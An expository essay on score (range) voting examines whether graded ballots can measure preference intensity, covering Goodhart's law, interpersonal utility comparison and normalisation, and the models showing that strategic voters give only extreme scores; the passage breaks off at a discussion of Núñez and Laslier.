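# Score Voting as a Measure of Preference Intensity: Proxy Failure and Strategic Rating

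## Score voting, preference intensity and Goodhart's law

Score voting is an electoral rule in which each voter grades every candidate on a fixed numerical scale, say from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. It is also called range voting or evaluative voting. Some economists prefer "utilitarian voting", because adding up grades resembles adding up how well an outcome suits each person. Approval voting is the same rule with only two grades, 0 and 1, so a voter marks as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most marks wins.

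Reformers like score voting because grades, unlike ordinary votes, can show how much a voter prefers one candidate to another. But the grades also decide the election, so a voter who wants her favourite to win has a reason to grade the main rival lower than she really rates him. If enough voters do this, the totals stop measuring what people think of the candidates. Economists call the general form of this problem Goodhart's law.

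Score voting also differs from most rules because a voter's grade for one candidate does not limit their grades for the others. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) treats this independence as a key feature of the rule. A voter with a single vote cannot give it to two candidates, and moving one candidate up a ranking moves another down. Cumulative voting, used in Germany and Luxembourg, lets voters show some strength of feeling by giving one candidate several points, but those points come out of a limited total.

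Theorists were slow to study graded ballots. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of fairness conditions, and most of the field followed him in studying rankings. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* says Arrow left out graded ballots because he expected voters to fill them in strategically. It argues that this was a poor reason to ignore them, since voters also have reasons to fill in rankings strategically. Theorists returned to approval voting around 1980 and to score voting around 2000.

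### Where people already use graded ballots

Until recently, French villages used something close to approval voting. Baujard and colleagues describe how voters could cross out the names of unwanted candidates for the municipal council, which amounts to approving the rest. A law of May 2025 extended list voting to communes with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants and, according to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale, abolished the old ballot on which voters could mix names. The Ministère de l'Intérieur warned villagers in *Tout savoir sur le nouveau mode de scrutin* (2026), a leaflet for the March 2026 elections, that striking out a name now makes the ballot void.

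Latvia still uses three grades in its parliamentary elections. A voter picks one party's list and may then mark any candidate on it "for" or "against", or leave the candidate blank. The electoral commission's counting guidelines, *Vadlīnijas par kandidātu balsu skaitīšanas metodēm* (Centrālā vēlēšanu komisija, 2026), include a method in which officials sort the altered ballots into those three piles for each candidate in turn. According to *2026 Latvian parliamentary election*, a candidate's total is the number of votes for the list plus the "for" marks minus the "against" marks, and the candidates with the highest totals take the party's seats. Every candidate on a list starts with the same number of list votes, so only the marks determine their order. This is score voting on the scale −1, 0, 1, though only among candidates of one party.

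Some cities have also used variants of score voting to let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, according to *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026). The same paper describes Ideas For Change, an online platform where users show stronger support by holding down a button for longer.

Graded evaluation is common outside politics. Examiners average marks to decide who passes, sports judges average scores to rank competitors, and French schools routinely mark work from 0 to 20. Score voting uses the same arithmetic, but the incentives are often different. A teacher usually has no personal stake in which pupil comes top, while a voter takes part because she cares who wins.

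### Order and strength

A ranking records the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. Suppose two voters both rank three candidates A, then B, then C. One likes A and B almost equally and strongly dislikes C. The other strongly prefers A and sees little difference between B and C. Because their rankings are identical, any rule that uses only rankings must treat the two voters alike.

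Economists describe the difference using utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person. Preference intensity is the gap between a person's utilities for two outcomes, which measures how much better one is than the other, not just which is better. If the first voter's utilities are 10, 9 and 0, and the second's are 10, 1 and 0, then the first cares very little whether A or B wins and the second cares a great deal.

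People have long tried to infer the intensity of preferences from rankings. The best-known attempt is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With four candidates, it gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. Borda's contemporary Condorcet thought the winner should be whoever beats every rival in a two-way comparison, a candidate theorists now call the Condorcet winner.

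A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head can still lose under the Borda count. *Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates. One candidate wins every head-to-head contest, but another has the highest Borda total, 44 points to 38. The Borda winner loses the closest of those contests, 11 votes to 10, but beats the weakest candidate 21 to 0, and Borda points reflect the size of that win.

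A Borda count still only estimates preference strength. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) points out that it assumes neighbouring places in a ranking are equally far apart. The paper proposes keeping the ranking and letting voters mark large gaps, so that a voter can show that she strongly prefers her first choice to her second but only slightly prefers her second to her third. Score voting goes further by letting her set the size of every gap, within the limits of the scale.

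A grade of this kind is a proxy, a quantity that people measure or maximise in place of the one that matters to them. The grade stands in for a utility, and a candidate's total stands in for how well that candidate would suit the whole electorate. The proxy works only if voters cast sincere ballots, whose grades reflect their own evaluations as closely as the scale allows. A strategic voter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, instead picks the ballot she expects to bring about the result she most wants, given what she knows about how others will vote.

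### An election with 100 voters

Take 100 voters, three candidates and a scale from 0 to 10. There are two groups, and everyone votes sincerely.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 55 voters | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Each of 45 voters | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 550 | 755 | 450 |

B wins easily, although B is nobody's first choice and 55 of the 100 voters prefer A.

If the grades equal the voters' true utilities and a point is worth the same to everyone, both strong assumptions, then B's lead in total points is the electorate's net gain from electing B instead of A. Each of the 55 voters loses 2 points, for a total of 110, and each of the 45 gains 7, for a total of 315, so the net gain is 205 points.

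Rules that use only the order of preference pick A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so A is the Condorcet winner. A also wins if each voter names only a favourite, and even the Borda count elects A, with 110 points against 100 for B and 90 for C. A's opponents think A is the worst candidate. The rankings show this, but they don't show that A's supporters like B almost as much as A.

Approval voting falls in between. If all voters approve the candidates they would grade above 5, B gets 100 approvals, A gets 55 and C gets 45. B wins, as under the full scale, but the 55 voters who prefer A to B can no longer show that preference. A voter with the same opinions but a threshold of 9 would also have cast a different ballot.

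A believer in majority rule can reasonably say that B should not win, since more than half the voters wanted A and would have elected A in a two-way contest. The disagreement is about what an election ought to add up. For a choice between two policies, *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) contrasts majority voting, which sums only preference orderings, with utilitarianism, which sums utilities that are comparable between people. The two procedures often agree, depending on how utilities are distributed across the population. The 55/45 election is constructed so that they disagree, which is the kind of case score voting is meant to address.

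One objection is that majority voting already takes some account of intensity. The same paper cites a conjecture by Ely that, where voting is voluntary, people with more at stake are more likely to turn out, which pushes majority decisions towards the utilitarian ones. In the example's two-way vote between A and B, the 45 who prefer B each have 7 points at stake, and the 55 who prefer A have only 2. If all of the 45 vote and at least 11 of the 55 stay at home, B wins by simple majority. So the objection has some force, but it relies on a fairly large difference in turnout. It also relies on a different kind of evidence from score voting. Turnout is a somewhat credible sign that a person cares because going to the polls takes time and trouble, whereas writing 0 on a score ballot takes no more effort than writing 8.

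### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to use the quantity of money as a guide. That quantity can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

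Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018). He expected some deterioration after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years, but was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Takeda and Ueda, writing on the velocity of money in Japan, trace the sentence to page 116 of his 1975 paper.

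Goodhart says he meant his law to be humorous and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The pattern he observed could also have more than one explanation. A country that picks the measure with the best track record will sometimes pick one whose record was partly luck, and that measure would have disappointed even if nobody had used it to set policy. But Goodhart also gives two reasons why using a measure for control should itself make the measure less reliable. People change their behaviour in response to a new policy. Authorities that have announced a target also want to be seen to hit it, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the number.

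The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is much stronger than the original. Goodhart described a tendency, whereas Strathern's wording rules out a measure that gets worse under pressure but remains useful.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s through his work on evaluating social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor.

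One of Campbell's examples came from schools in Texarkana. Outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, and that they had done so. Campbell thought that tests can be a good guide to achievement when teachers are teaching for general competence, but that they lose that value once the score becomes the purpose of the lessons.

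Campbell also found it useful to think of social indicators as akin to votes, since both feed into political decisions. In Chicago, he noted, officials took elaborate precautions against voting fraud and few precautions with the census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell believed they were right, because votes had long determined jobs, money and power, so people had always had a reason to tamper with them, while until recently hardly anything had depended on the census.

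### A reading and a lever

Campbell was worried about corrupt counts. Score voting has a subtler problem, because a voter can legally weaken the measure through the scores she gives. Each score both reports her opinion and affects the result.

In an opinion poll with no consequences, a voter among the 55 who favour A has no obvious reason to give B anything other than 8. In the election, her 8 for B offsets most of her 10 for A, and B is the candidate most likely to keep A out. She can reduce this offset by exaggerating, which means giving grades further apart than her evaluations. On her own she will almost never change the outcome, but if all 55 lower B to 0, A wins. The returning officer cannot tell these zeros from those of voters who cannot bear B.

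She need not be acting dishonestly, either. The instructions on a score ballot give her a range of numbers and a rule for counting them, and she may reasonably take her task to be electing the best candidate she can rather than reporting her feelings. Texarkana's contractors made much the same defence, but it is more convincing from a voter because she never agreed to supply anyone with a measurement.

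Neither law quantifies how much information about intensity the grades lose. Goodhart's "tend to" is compatible with losing nearly all of it or only a little. The laws also don't establish how good the measure was to begin with. The table above assumes that an 8 from one voter and a 7 from another are amounts of the same thing, which can be false even if every voter is sincere.

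## What a score would have to measure

A sincere voter still has to decide whether to grade candidates by how much she wants each to win or by how well she thinks each would do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as normal uses of a ballot. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) point out in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* that theorists have mostly studied the rule's formal properties and have done much less work on how people turn preferences into grades.

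Even if a voter considers only her own preferences, she could report which gambles she would choose, how strongly she feels, or how much each candidate would affect her life. These can give quite different numbers.

### Gambles, feelings and well-being

When economists put a number on a preference, they usually use the utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined in the 1940s, which is based on choices between gambles. A voter's utility is set at 1 for her favourite candidate, A, and at 0 for her least favourite, C. Her utility for B is the probability p at which she is indifferent between B winning for certain and a gamble in which A wins with probability p and C wins otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her choices meet a few consistency conditions (her preferences never run in a circle, for example), she will always choose the gamble with the higher expected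 utility.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer. Multiplying all her utilities by 20 and adding 5 gives numbers that predict exactly the same choices. Only the relative size of the gaps carries information. If B is at 0.8, the gap between C and B is four times the gap between B and A.

Now suppose this voter feels that moving from C to B would be exactly as big an improvement as moving from B to A. A score based on her feelings would put B halfway, at 5 out of 10. But she prefers a guaranteed B to a coin toss between A and C, and she keeps choosing B until the gamble gives A an 80% chance. A score based on those choices would give B an 8. The two scores can differ without contradiction because she dislikes risk, and her choices between gambles reflect that dislike as well as the strength of her feelings. Arrow objected in 1951 that using utilities derived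 from gambles to decide how to share out income would let people's taste for gambling determine who gets what.

Her well-being may not match what she feels or chooses today. If B would close a hospital she will need in three years, B could be the worst of the three for her. Ng (1990), who defends utilitarianism, separates the question of whether to add up utilities from the question of whether they stand for preferences or happiness.

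The choice between these measures can change who wins. In the election with 100 voters, B beat A by 755 points to 550. Suppose the voters based those grades on which gambles they would accept, and both groups dislike risk. If they graded by strength of feeling instead, the 55 voters might put B at 5 rather than 8, and the 45 might put B at 4 rather than 7. B's total would fall to 455 and A would win, although every voter graded sincerely both times.

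Reformers who say that grades show how much a voter prefers one candidate to another probably mean felt strength, but there is no agreed test for it. Gambles do provide a test, at least in principle, so most of the theory relies on them.

### Comparing one voter with another

A score total also adds one person's numbers to another's. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that economists had no scientific basis for doing this with satisfactions. He held that a person can compare two of their own satisfactions, but that no observation lets anyone compare one person's with another's. He later retold a story about an official in India who told a Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but did not think he could refute him scientifically.

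Arrow built his theorem on the same doubt. In a passage quoted in *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), he wrote that when two people disagree about x and y, one must know how each compares x and y with other alternatives too in order to establish which of them has the stronger preference. Using that information would violate one of Arrow's own conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between x and y not depend on what people think of anything else.

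The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case for adding utilities anyway. In 1955 he assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that society as a whole does so too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) explains that society could give almost no weight to people whose tastes it considers bad, or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual. Under Harsanyi's original condition the weights could be negative, though a slightly stronger condition rules that out.

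Harsanyi had another argument that would settle the weights. If you had to choose between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the one you chose, you would want the one with the highest average utility. But you would first have to compare being one person, with her tastes, to being another person, with his. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would make these comparisons in the same way. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that other writers have disputed this assumption at length.

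The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem merely represent people's choices between gambles, and that adding up these numbers rather than others is arbitrary. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, concedes much of this, writing that utilities in her framework seem to have meaning "only as measures of preferences".

### Giving every voter the same range

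A score ballot comes with a simple way to fill in Harsanyi's missing weights, because every voter gets the same scale. She can give her best candidate the top grade, give her worst candidate 0 and place the rest in proportion. This is range normalisation:

v(c) = (u(c) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

Here u(c) is her utility for candidate c, and u_min and u_max are her utilities for the worst and best candidates on the ballot. The result runs from 0 to 1, so she multiplies it by 10 to score on a scale from 0 to 10. If she likes all the candidates equally, the formula would divide by zero, so theorists give every candidate a 0. Multiplying her utilities by 20 and adding 5 doesn't change the result, because the formula cancels both changes.

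Warren Smith, a mathematician and long-standing advocate of score voting, calls this "scaled utility voting" in *Range voting* (2000). Smith's encyclopedia entry, also titled "Range voting", advises voters using a 0-to-99 scale to give the best candidate 99 and the worst 0.

Dhillon and Mertens gave the approach its main theoretical defence. They prove that "relative utilitarianism", their name for the rule that adds up range-normalised utilities, is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They mainly weaken the independence condition, so that society's ranking can change when people's preferences change only in intensity.

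Börgers and Choo give a simpler version of the argument. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, with every utility already on a scale from 0 to 1, and ask how society trades off one person's interests against another's. They then add three conditions:

- The rate of exchange between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight then depends on nobody else, so an unusual minority gets no special protection.
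- The rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some gamble over the remaining ones. This makes each person's weight constant, whatever she prefers, so society can't penalise bad taste.
- Swapping two people's preferences makes no difference to society's choice. All the weights must then be equal.

Börgers and Choo offer these conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, and don't argue that a planner ought to accept them. They also report errors in Dhillon's earlier proof. Their own proof requires more than six times as many options as people, which is reasonable for choices such as tax codes, but an election with 100 voters would need over 600 candidates. Voters can still use the formula with three candidates, but this proof doesn't show that it is the only one that meets the conditions.

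These theorems start with no comparisons between people and end with a rule that compares everyone. Dhillon attributes this to anonymity, the requirement that swapping people's preferences changes nothing. Anonymity does more than ensure fairness here, because choices between gambles don't show whether one person cares more than another overall. Treating people with matching choices alike therefore means treating them as if they care equally. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive relative utilitarianism from a condition of impartiality between two people whose conflicting preferences are equally strong. If gambles are the only evidence, "equally strong" can hardly mean more than an equal share of each person's own range.

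### What the common range costs

Suppose, contrary to Robbins, that we can compare different people's gains and losses and know how much each voter has at stake. Three voters choose between A and B. If A wins instead of B, two of them gain 10 units each and the third loses 100.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
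| Voter 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

A wins by 20 points to 10, at a net loss of 80 units of utility, even though nobody has exaggerated or made a mistake. Each voter's weight is the inverse of her range, as Dhillon observes, so a unit of utility for the third voter counts a tenth as much as a unit for either of the others.

When scores are normalised and there are only two candidates, every voter who isn't indifferent gives one candidate 10 and the other 0. The candidate with more supporters wins, so the method is just majority rule. A voter who barely prefers A has the same influence as one whose livelihood depends on B. Dhillon regards this link to majority rule as a point in favour of relative utilitarianism. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike and always responds to a change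 of mind. Dhillon describes her result as close to a generalisation of his theorem to more options.

In Smith's computer simulations, the loss from rescaling varied with the number of candidates. In one set, Smith gave 20 voters random utilities and measured how far the winner's total utility fell short of the best candidate's. With two candidates, honest score ballots had an average shortfall of 0.142, the same as voting for a single favourite. Unscaled true utilities would have had no shortfall, so rescaling caused all of the shortfall in score voting. With five candidates, the shortfall dropped to 0.049 for score voting and rose to 0.486 for single votes.

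That is a large advantage, but it depends partly on Smith's choice to draw all the utilities from the same interval. With more candidates, each voter's best and worst candidates tend to lie closer to the ends of that interval, so the voters' ranges become more alike and rescaling distorts less. If some people have ten times as much at stake as others, adding candidates won't remove the difference.

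One can defend the loss of 80 units by arguing that an election should give people an equal say regardless of their stake. Range normalisation removes the Brahmin's tenfold weight and the third voter's for the same reason, and it cannot distinguish between them. I think equal say is a respectable principle for a democracy, but it is hard to combine with the promise that strong preferences will count for more.

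Sen also pointed out that range normalisation is only one way to put people on a common scale. One could instead set each person's worst option to 0 and make her utilities for all the options add up to 1. For the two voters from the last section, with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 and of 10, 1 and 0, range normalisation gives A the same top grade. The other method, which is not obviously more or less fair, gives A about 0.53 from the first voter and 0.91 from the second, because the first has to divide her total between two candidates she likes.

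The philosopher Daniel Hausman drew a more drastic conclusion in the 1990s. He argued that if a person's well-being consists only in getting what she prefers, then the only defensible way to compare two people is by how far up their own ranges they are. But he found it unbelievable that someone with modest hopes and someone with grand ones would be equally well off whenever each was halfway up. He took this as a reason to reject the idea that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. A supporter of score voting who accepts his argument can keep range normalisation, but should stop describing the totals as measurements of welfare.

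### Candidates who change the scale

Because the formula uses the best and worst candidates on the ballot, a voter's grades depend on who else is standing. Suppose C withdraws from the 100-voter election. The 55 voters who gave A 10 and B 8 now give B 0, because B is their worst remaining candidate. The 45 who gave B 7 now give B 10, because B is their best. A wins by 550 to 450. B won when C was on the ballot, so C's presence changed the winner even though C came last.

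Under score voting, officials could strike a losing candidate from the ballots and still elect the same winner, which Smith counts as a strength. This is true of ballots already cast, but voters who normalise would have cast different ballots if they had known that C wasn't standing.

A new candidate can have the opposite effect. Suppose D joins the three-voter election, with a utility of −190 for voters 1 and 2 and 0 for voter 3, the same as A. The utilities of voters 1 and 2 now range from −190 to 10, which raises the score they each give B from 0 to 9.5. B wins with 29 points to A's 20 and D's 0, because voters 1 and 2 now score B relative to a much worse candidate.

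Here it would help to leave D out of the scale, since all three voters prefer B to D. The measure of inefficiency in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) does something similar by rescaling each person's utilities over the Pareto frontier, the outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The frontier excludes D. But voters would need to know everyone else's preferences to find it. The method also wouldn't have helped when C withdrew, because 45 voters preferred C to every other candidate.

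Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, ask which options should set the ends of the scale. They borrow an example from Pearce about five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale includes only x and y, four children give x the top grade and one gives it to y, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes imaginable but unavailable options in which one of the healthy children dies instead, the extra toy is worth almost nothing by comparison. The four children might then give x a 1 and y a 0.999, while the fifth gives x a 0 and y something close to 1, so y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

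There is also a case against including imaginary options, because the right choice can depend on what else is available. Peitler and Schlag cite Sen's example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. They prove that rescaling over the available options and rescaling over all possible options each follow from keeping one of Arrow's demands and relaxing another. The first approach ignores preferences about unavailable options, but removing an option can change how society ranks the rest. The second keeps the ranking stable but lets unavailable options influence it.

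### Imagined extremes and equal variance

Ballot instructions could follow the second approach by reserving 10 for an ideal candidate and 0 for a terrible one, even if no such candidate is running. C's withdrawal would then not change anyone's grades for A and B. *Fair Utilitarianism* allows for this by describing the usual scaling as giving 1 to a "good" option and 0 to a "bad" one, which are generally but not necessarily the best and the worst.

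With imagined extremes, the third voter in the table can show that she has more at stake. If all three voters imagine an ideal and a terrible candidate who are 200 units apart, the first two each grade A half a point above B, the third grades B 5 points above A, and B wins. But this result depends on the voters imagining similarly wide ranges. If the third voter imagines extremes 1,000 units apart and the others only 20, the first two each put A 5 points ahead, the third puts B 1 point ahead, and A wins again. In general, B wins if the third voter's imagined range is less than five times as wide as the others'.

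So using imagined extremes still requires a comparison between people, because we have to ask whether one person's idea of a terrible candidate is as bad as another's. Labels beside the grades might help align these ideas, though voters also interpret labels differently. Whoever chooses the extremes also gains power. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can freely pick the relevant options could justify nearly any decision, and an official who writes ballot instructions has some of the same freedom.

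Another possibility is to equalise how spread out each voter's utilities are overall, which doesn't rely only on the two extremes. Variance normalisation subtracts a voter's average utility across the candidates, ū, and divides by the standard deviation, σ, which measures how far her utilities typically lie from that average:

v(c) = (u(c) − ū) / σ

Suppose one voter's utilities for four candidates are 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another's are 10, 0, 0 and 0. Range normalisation gives both voters a gap of 10 points between the candidates they like and the ones they don't. Variance normalisation gives the first voter a gap of 2 and the second a gap of about 2.3, because the second voter has only one strong opinion to express and is indifferent among the other candidates. Variance normalisation seems a reasonable way to give people an equal say.

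Variance normalisation has its own weaknesses. If a candidate almost identical to the second voter's favourite enters the race, her gap shrinks to about 2.04, even though her opinion of everyone else is unchanged. Range normalisation doesn't have this problem. Like range normalisation, variance normalisation gives every voter the same gap when there are two candidates, so the voter with 100 units at stake still loses. Voters also can't simply be told to score this way, because the results include negative numbers and don't fit within fixed limits, so officials would have to rescale every ballot after the vote.

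All of these methods rescale first and add afterwards. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues against this procedure for choosing a compromise, and prefers bargaining solutions that pick a point on the Pareto frontier directly. That may be sensible when a few parties are negotiating, but it abandons the simple addition that makes score voting attractive.

### Smith's account of a score

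Smith compares score voting with an ideal he calls honest utility voting. Each voter states her actual utility for each candidate, in agreed units and without limits, and the candidate with the highest total wins. He considers this the best possible rule if voters are perfectly honest, but hopeless in practice because one liar could decide the election by claiming an enormous utility. In 2000 he knew of only one use of it, in judging boxing matches.

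He also suggests a use for score voting among computer programs. Suppose 77 programs try to match a video image to one of 100 faces. Each program reports a log-likelihood for every face, a standard measure of how well that face fits the image. Adding up the reports makes sense because a common procedure, based on each program's past performance, produces all the numbers. Voters have no such procedure for their utilities.

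Limiting everyone to the same scale reduces the damage a liar can do. Smith adds that honest scaled ballots would elect the best candidate for society if every voter's best and worst candidates were equally far apart in utility. That is a strong assumption, and the election with three voters shows what can go wrong without it.

Smith has a different answer to the worry that one voter's 6 may not mean the same as another's. He says that a score's only meaning is its mathematical effect on who wins, and that this meaning is precise and the same for everyone. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, likewise defines utilitarian voting by what voters may write on the ballot. The term covers any rule that lets them rank the alternatives with the scores on a given scale, including approval voting.

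Smith's answer correctly describes the count, since a 6 adds six points no matter who gives it. But scores with equal effects can represent very unequal preferences. Voter 1's 10 for A and voter 3's 10 for B each add ten points, although voter 3 has ten times as much at stake. And if a score means only its effect, no score can be inaccurate. A voter who loves B and gives B a 0 would only be making a choice about the result, not misreporting her preference.

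Smith doesn't stick to this view when he argues for score voting. In one example, 51 of 100 voters give C 9, A 7 and B 0. Another 40 give B 9, A 7 and C 0, and the last 9 support only A. More than half the voters put C first, but A wins on points, and Smith says that most people find it obvious that A would be better for society. I agree, because a 7 beside a 9 suggests that the voters who gave A a 7 would be nearly as happy with A as with their favourite. If the 7 means only seven points for A, the example explains why A wins but gives no reason to think A is better for society.

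The two claims are not strictly contradictory. Under the rules of an auction, a bid is just an offer to pay, yet economists can use bids to estimate how much people value things because a bidder who offers too much may have to pay it. A defender of score voting could similarly say that a score is an effect under the rules, and that voters choose scores that follow their intensities. But the second part is a claim about behaviour that Smith's definition does not support, and voters, unlike bidders, pay nothing for inflating a score. That claim also brings back the original worry, because intensities add up to something meaningful only if voters share a unit.

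Scores can still show the relative strength of one voter's preferences if she is sincere and normalises her utilities. If she grades A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, her preference for A over B is a quarter as strong as her preference for B over C. But to add her 8 to another voter's 7, we have to decide how much her range of utilities should count relative to that voter's, and neither ballot contains the information needed to decide.

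## Why strategic voters give only top and bottom scores

Suppose a voter cares only about who wins. Her ballot matters only when the leading candidates are so close that a few points decide the winner, so she should choose her scores for that case. In a large electorate, this almost always means giving each candidate either the top or the bottom score.

### The value of one more point

Economists often study this choice with a model from Myerson and Weber (1993), *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*. Each voter has a utility for every candidate and, for each pair of candidates i and j, a pivot probability p_ij, which is her estimate of the chance that the two tie for first place. If she grades i above j, her chance of changing the winner from j to i in the model is p_ij multiplied by the gap between the two grades.

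Multiplying by the gap makes sense in a large election. A 10-point gap can overturn leads up to ten times as large as a 1-point gap can. When totals run into the millions, these small leads are all about equally likely, so the 10-point gap is about ten times as likely to change the result. The model also ignores three-way ties and assumes that one ballot is too small to affect the pivot probabilities.

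Her expected gain from casting a ballot b, compared with abstaining, is

E(b) = Σ (b_i − b_j) · p_ij · (u_i − u_j)

where b_i is her grade for candidate i, u_i is her utility if i wins, and the sum covers every pair of candidates. Each pair contributes the chance that her ballot changes the winner, multiplied by how much better or worse the new winner would be for her. Collecting the terms that contain each grade gives

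E(b) = Σ b_i · G_i, where G_i = Σ_j p_ij · (u_i − u_j)

G_i is the value to the voter of giving candidate i one more point. It doesn't depend on any of her grades, so the tenth point is worth as much as the first. She should therefore give i the top grade if G_i is positive and the bottom grade if it is negative. A middle grade is never better than an extreme one, and it is equally good only when G_i is zero.

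Only the relative sizes of the pivot probabilities affect a voter's choice. Suppose one of the 55 voters whose utilities for A, B and C are 10, 8 and 0 thinks that a tie, if there is one, has an 80% chance of being between A and B, 15% between B and C, and 5% between A and C.

| Candidate | Calculation | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.80 × (−2) + 0.15 × 8 | −0.4 |
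| C | 0.05 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−8) | −1.7 |

Her sincere ballot is worth 10 × 2.1 − 8 × 0.4 = 17.8. Lowering B to 0 raises that to 21, even though she likes B nearly as much as A. Exaggeration can also help a second choice. If she thought a tie between B and C had a 25% chance and one between A and B a 70% chance, each point for B would be worth 0.6, and she would gain by raising B to 10.

A simpler model, based on regret, also leads to ballots with only top and bottom scores. Once the voter learns which two candidates came top, she wishes she had given 10 to the one she prefers and 0 to the other. Her regret is the total distance between those grades and the ones she gave. Each extra point she gives a candidate changes her expected regret by the same amount, so her best grade for him is either 10 or 0. She gives him 10 if he is more likely to be the one she prefers of the top two than the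 one she likes less. This rule depends on the order of her preferences but not on the size of the gaps between them, which can still matter in Myerson and Weber's model.

### What an extreme ballot still shows

To see how much it matters, let a voter's utilities for A, B and C be 10, m and 0. B gets the top grade if

m > 10 · p_AB / (p_AB + p_BC)

If the two ties are equally likely, the threshold is 5. With the beliefs in the table it is about 8.4, so voters with m = 1 and m = 8 both give B a 0, while a voter with m = 9 gives B a 10. An analyst who knew a voter's beliefs could therefore work out only whether her m was above or below the threshold, and the ballot doesn't record those beliefs.

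An extreme ballot is completely honest for a voter who sees candidates only as acceptable or unacceptable. *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* suggests that approval voters could choose to see candidates this way. Once they decided who was acceptable, they would have just one best ballot, and it would be sincere. The essay concedes that this only moves the strategy to the decision about where to draw the line. A voter may move that line whenever the polls change, which makes it harder to infer intensity from the ballot.

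Polls can even remove the small role that intensity still plays. Myerson and Weber's model includes an assumption about beliefs: if voters expect A to finish ahead of B, they think a tie between A and any third candidate is far more likely than a tie between B and that candidate. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derives a similar pattern by assuming that each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded. A strategic voter can then follow a short rule:

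- Approve every candidate she prefers to the expected winner.
- Approve the expected winner only if she prefers him to the expected runner-up.
- Approve nobody else.

This rule uses only the order of her preferences. The two voters described earlier, with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 and of 10, 1 and 0, have identical rankings, so they cast the same strategic ballot if they have seen the same polls. Their ballots then don't show the difference in intensity that score voting was supposed to measure.

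Laslier's result depends on one possible tie being much more likely than the next. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, study three-candidate elections in which the number of voters is random. They look for stable equilibria, where no voter wants to change her ballot even if her beliefs about others' ballots are slightly wrong. None of these equilibria satisfies Myerson and Weber's assumptions about likely ties. Some depend only on the order of preferences. In others, a voter approves her second choice only if her utility for him is above a cutoff, so intensity still affects her ballot, but only by determining whether she approves him.

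### Why extra grades make no difference

In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) ask whether letting strategic voters express nuanced opinions is useful. Their answer relies on extremal ballots, those that treat candidates differently and are not mixtures of other available ballots.

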